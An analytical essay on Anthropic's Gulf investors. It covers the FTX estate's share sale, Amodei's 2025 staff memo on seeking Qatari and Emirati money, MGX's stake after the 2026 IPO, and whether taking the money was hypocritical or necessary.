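In early 2024 FTX's bankruptcy estate was selling its Anthropic shares, by then about 8% of the company, to repay the exchange's customers. The Block relayed a March CNBC report that Anthropic had ruled out Saudi buyers, with its executives citing national security. Anthropic wasn't running the sale, but its founders had the right to reject buyers, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rival Anthropic seeks new investors*.

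Abu Dhabi, the richest of the United Arab Emirates, fared better. Blockworks' *FTX to sell $884M of Anthropic shares* reported, citing court documents, that the largest buyer would be ATIC Third International Investment Company. It was to buy 16 million shares, more than half of those on sale, for nearly $500 million. ATIC is associated with Mubadala, an investment fund tied to Abu Dhabi's unelected government. The trading firm Jane Street was to buy nearly $100 million worth and funds run by Fidelity over $44 million.

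So Anthropic's refusal of Saudi money did not reflect a rule against money from autocracies. There may have been security reasons to treat the two governments differently, but both are absolute monarchies. Still, the FTX sale is a weaker precedent than it looks. Anthropic tolerated a Gulf shareholder but did not ask one for money, and the buyers paid FTX's estate rather than Anthropic.

Amodei had meanwhile argued in public that democracies should "set the terms by which powerful AI is brought into the world", so that autocracies could not overpower them. The Decoder's *Anthropic’s CEO admits compromising with authoritarian regimes to secure AI funding* contrasts this view with what he told his staff in July 2025. Strictly, the view is about who controls AI and doesn't settle who may own shares in an AI company. But investors usually buy large stakes partly to gain influence over a company,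 so Amodei needed a way to take the money without giving them that influence.

### The message to staff

In a Slack message that Wired published on 21 July 2025, Amodei told employees that Anthropic would look for investors in Qatar and the United Arab Emirates. "I really wish we weren't in this position, but we are," he wrote, as The American Bazaar quotes him. According to Benzinga, he put the capital available in the Middle East at $100 billion or more, over five times what Anthropic had raised in its history, and thought it would be "substantially harder to stay on the frontier" without that money.

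He admitted that the investment would probably enrich dictators. He wanted a "narrowly scoped, purely financial investment" to keep them from also gaining leverage. He worried that Anthropic might still grow dependent on these investors, since a company hoping for their money in the next round will find it harder to refuse them other things. He also expected people to call him a hypocrite.

The most quoted line in the message is Amodei's remark that "No bad person should ever benefit from our success" is a difficult principle to run a business on. The column replaces "benefit" with "profit", though The Decoder, Benzinga and The American Bazaar, all quoting the message as Wired published it, have "benefit". The change is small but slightly unfair to Amodei. No company that sells to the public can stop bad people from benefiting, because some of them will use the product, so the principle as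 he wrote it is impossible to follow. A private company has much more control over who profits, since it can often choose its shareholders, so the column's version makes him seem to give up a principle he could have kept.

### Capital and data centres

Amodei told The Economist that he still had security concerns about American companies building data centres in the Gulf, but that he had become more relaxed about taking investment from the region. "Those are big sources of capital," he explained.

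The data centres were the more contentious subject in Washington, where Ben Buchanan, an Anthropic adviser, had angered the White House by opposing Trump's plan to send AI chips to the Gulf. Companies want to build in the region because the Gulf monarchies have plenty of energy and money, and their rulers can approve construction quickly. The Baker Institute (2026), a research centre at Rice University, blames planning and energy constraints for Europe's slower progress on data centres.

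A government has considerable power over a data centre in its country. A trained model is a very large file of numbers, called weights, and the computers that run the model must hold a copy. The government could send people into the building to steal that copy, or order local staff to hand it over. Anthropic could not get it back, and whoever took it could run the model without the classifiers that normally check what users ask. The government could also seize the chips and use them for its own models, which is close to what Amodei fears from chip sales to China. Even by threatening to cut off the electricity, it could put strong pressure on Anthropic, whose customers would depend on those computers. A data centre in the Gulf is also within range of Iranian missiles.

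These risks depend on what the data centre does. A small site that runs an older model for local customers exposes little, while one that trains the next frontier model exposes almost everything a lab has. Encryption and American staff would reduce the risk of theft, but they wouldn't help much against a government willing to seize the building. Supporters of Gulf data centres can also argue, as Huang does about China, that it is better for the region to depend on American technology than to buy somebody else's.

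Selling shares to Gulf investors is much safer for Anthropic than putting data centres in the Gulf. A shareholder owns a claim on the profits and can't copy the model. Shares also give Abu Dhabi less bargaining power. Because Anthropic is a Delaware corporation, the American government could freeze Abu Dhabi's shares in a serious quarrel, whereas Abu Dhabi could seize a data centre on its own territory. Amodei's distinction is therefore sensible, at least on security grounds.

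### MGX and the other Gulf investors

The most important Gulf investor in Anthropic is MGX, an Abu Dhabi firm that invests in AI. The emirate conceived it in 2023, soon after ChatGPT appeared, and wants it to manage more than $100 billion, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic Deals Power Abu Dhabi’s $100 Billion AI Bet* (2026). Mubadala and the AI company G42 launched it in 2024.

MGX already held Anthropic shares when it helped lead the $30 billion funding round of February 2026. In announcing that round, Anthropic (2026) also named the Qatar Investment Authority, Qatar's state fund, among the significant investors, but no Saudi state fund. Both MGX and the Qatari fund invested again in the $65 billion round that May, as Semafor's *UAE ups pre-IPO stake in Anthropic* (2026) and Zawya's *Qatar’s QIA doubles down on Anthropic in $65bln funding round* report. MGX then bought more shares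 when Anthropic went public in November. Rahman (2026), in *How Anthropic co-founders and investors are expected to make billions*, also counts the private Dubai property company Damac among the early investors.

The sums are harder to establish. *From data centres to $20b Anthropic gain* (Varghese, 2026) reports that an MGX spokesperson put the firm's paper gain at about $20 billion at the closing price on the first day of trading. MGX's shares must have been worth more than the gain, so it owned over 1% of Anthropic, which was valued at $1.75 trillion. 界面's *Anthropic创纪录IPO助阿布扎比AI投资机构MGX浮盈200亿美元* (2026) reports that this stake would make MGX one of Anthropic's largest institutional shareholders, apart from its strategic partners and founders.

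The purchases MGX made in 2026 can't explain most of that gain. Two days before Anthropic announced the February round, Bloomberg's *MGX Said to Near Investment in Anthropic’s $20 Billion Fundraise* (2026) reported talks about investing "hundreds of millions of dollars". Anthropic's valuation rose 4.6-fold between that round and its first day on the stock market, so even a $900 million investment would have gained only about $3.2 billion. To make the rest from the May round, MGX would have had to invest at least $20 billion, nearly a third of the round, and it would very likely have announced an investment that large.

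MGX must therefore have got many of its shares earlier and more cheaply. Some may be the FTX shares, since Mubadala is one of MGX's founders. The stake ATIC was buying for nearly $500 million was then about 4% of Anthropic. If later share issues had diluted it to 1%, it would still have been worth about $17.5 billion in November. This is a guess, but it matters to the argument over the memo. If it is right, most of Abu Dhabi's gain comes from a purchase that brought Anthropic no money and that Anthropic's founders could apparently have blocked.

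### How much influence the shares give

When the column appeared, nobody outside the company knew what rights a Gulf investor would get. The prospectus now shows that any outside shareholder has little formal power, because the founders keep a majority of the general vote and that vote elects only three of the seven directors. Anthropic also has a class of shares with no general vote, held mainly by strategic business partners. MGX is a financial investor, so it probably holds ordinary shares, which would give it roughly 1% of the vote.

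Investors can also have influence without votes. Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, explains that Anthropic's suppliers have contractual rights beyond those their shares give them. The chipmaker AMD, for instance, agreed to buy up to $5 billion of stock in stages, as Anthropic received and installed its chips. Google promised $20 billion of further financing, subject to conditions, and has $10 billion left to provide after buying $10 billion of shares in November. A company that can withhold money or chips has leverage over Anthropic, though Zinner points out that a company can have such rights without having used them to apply pressure. Amazon and Google also own 14.6% and 13.4% of Anthropic, far more than MGX does, but neither has a general vote.

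A fund that has only bought shares can do less. It can sell them or decline to buy more, and Amodei worried about depending on such funds to keep buying. This was a real danger in 2025, when Anthropic was losing money and needed a new funding round every few months. The danger is smaller now because Anthropic expects to keep about $117 billion, after fees, from its November share sales, more than the $100 billion Amodei had thought was available in the whole Middle East.

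The identity of the investor is a better reason for concern. MGX's chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, is also the national security adviser of the United Arab Emirates. His interest in AI is more than financial, even if MGX's contract with Anthropic may be "purely financial". Besides the higher share price that any fund manager wants, a security adviser may want chips, data centres or early access to a model like Mythos, and he can ask for them in the same conversation as the next investment. Anthropic can refuse, and Amodei's record with Nvidia is encouraging, since he kept attacking its chip sales to China after it had agreed to invest $10 billion in Anthropic.

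MGX also owns parts of OpenAI and xAI. This gives it less reason to favor one lab over the others, but it also means that one foreign government has a stake in three of the leading American labs. According to Varghese, MGX's directors reviewed the revenue growth of Anthropic and OpenAI at a board meeting in October 2026. That information is useful to an investor and fairly harmless. Knowing how the labs train their models would be very different, but nothing suggests that MGX does.

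### The charge of hypocrisy

Futurism's *So Much for Ethical AI* called the memo "a major reversal" by a company that had long presented itself as the ethical alternative to OpenAI. Kurko (2025), in *Anthropic Opens Door to Gulf Investment*, also wrote of an "ethical reversal". Both were referring to Anthropic's earlier refusal of Saudi money, and on that point they overstate the change. Anthropic had allowed Abu Dhabi to invest at the time of that refusal, and in 2025 it was looking to the Emirates and Qatar, not Saudi Arabia. The real change was that Anthropic was now seeking Gulf investment itself.

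A harder objection is that Amodei wants Nvidia to give up sales to an autocracy for the sake of democracy while he takes an autocracy's money. He can answer that chips give a government the means to build powerful AI, whereas shares give it only a profit. That answer is good but incomplete, because profits can buy chips. MGX invests in data centres as well as labs. It and its partners have committed $5 billion to expanding Aligned Data Centers, which they recently bought, and MGX's gain on Anthropic is four times that. But Abu Dhabi was already extremely rich, and American export controls limit its chip purchases more than its budget does, so the extra money probably makes little difference to what it can build.

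Amodei also relaxed his scruples, a little too conveniently, about capital, the one thing Anthropic needed. His distinction between capital and data centres would be more convincing if he had drawn it before he wanted the money.

Amodei's main defence of taking Gulf money is that it was necessary. Anthropic's competitors were already taking it and would have had more to spend on computing. Fortune (2026) lists Saudi Arabia's Kingdom Holding and the state funds of Oman and Qatar among the investors in xAI's round of December 2024, and MGX has invested in OpenAI repeatedly. If Anthropic had refused, the Gulf states would still have owned stakes in leading labs, and Anthropic, which Amodei considers the most cautious of those labs, would have fallen behind.

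This is a serious argument, but it is close to Nvidia's case for selling chips to China. Amodei rejects that case because he thinks China can't easily replace Nvidia's chips. To be consistent, he has to show that Gulf money was hard for Anthropic to replace, or at least that taking it did little harm.

The record since then gives little support to Amodei's first point. If MGX invested what Bloomberg reported in February 2026, it supplied at most about 3% of that round, which had dozens of other investors. Anthropic could surely have found the money elsewhere. The Qatari contributions may have been larger, and in July 2025 Amodei couldn't have known how eager investors would become. Even a replaceable investor helps, because with more bidders the company gives up fewer shares for each dollar. But getting a better price is a different reason from the one he gave his staff, which was staying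 on the frontier.

His second point is stronger, since Anthropic seems to have given Gulf investors very little beyond the chance to make money. They have made a lot of money, as he predicted. Anthropic now has little control over whether Gulf investors profit, because a listed company doesn't choose who buys its shares. The Saudi investors it turned away in 2024 have been able to buy them on the Nasdaq since 19 November.
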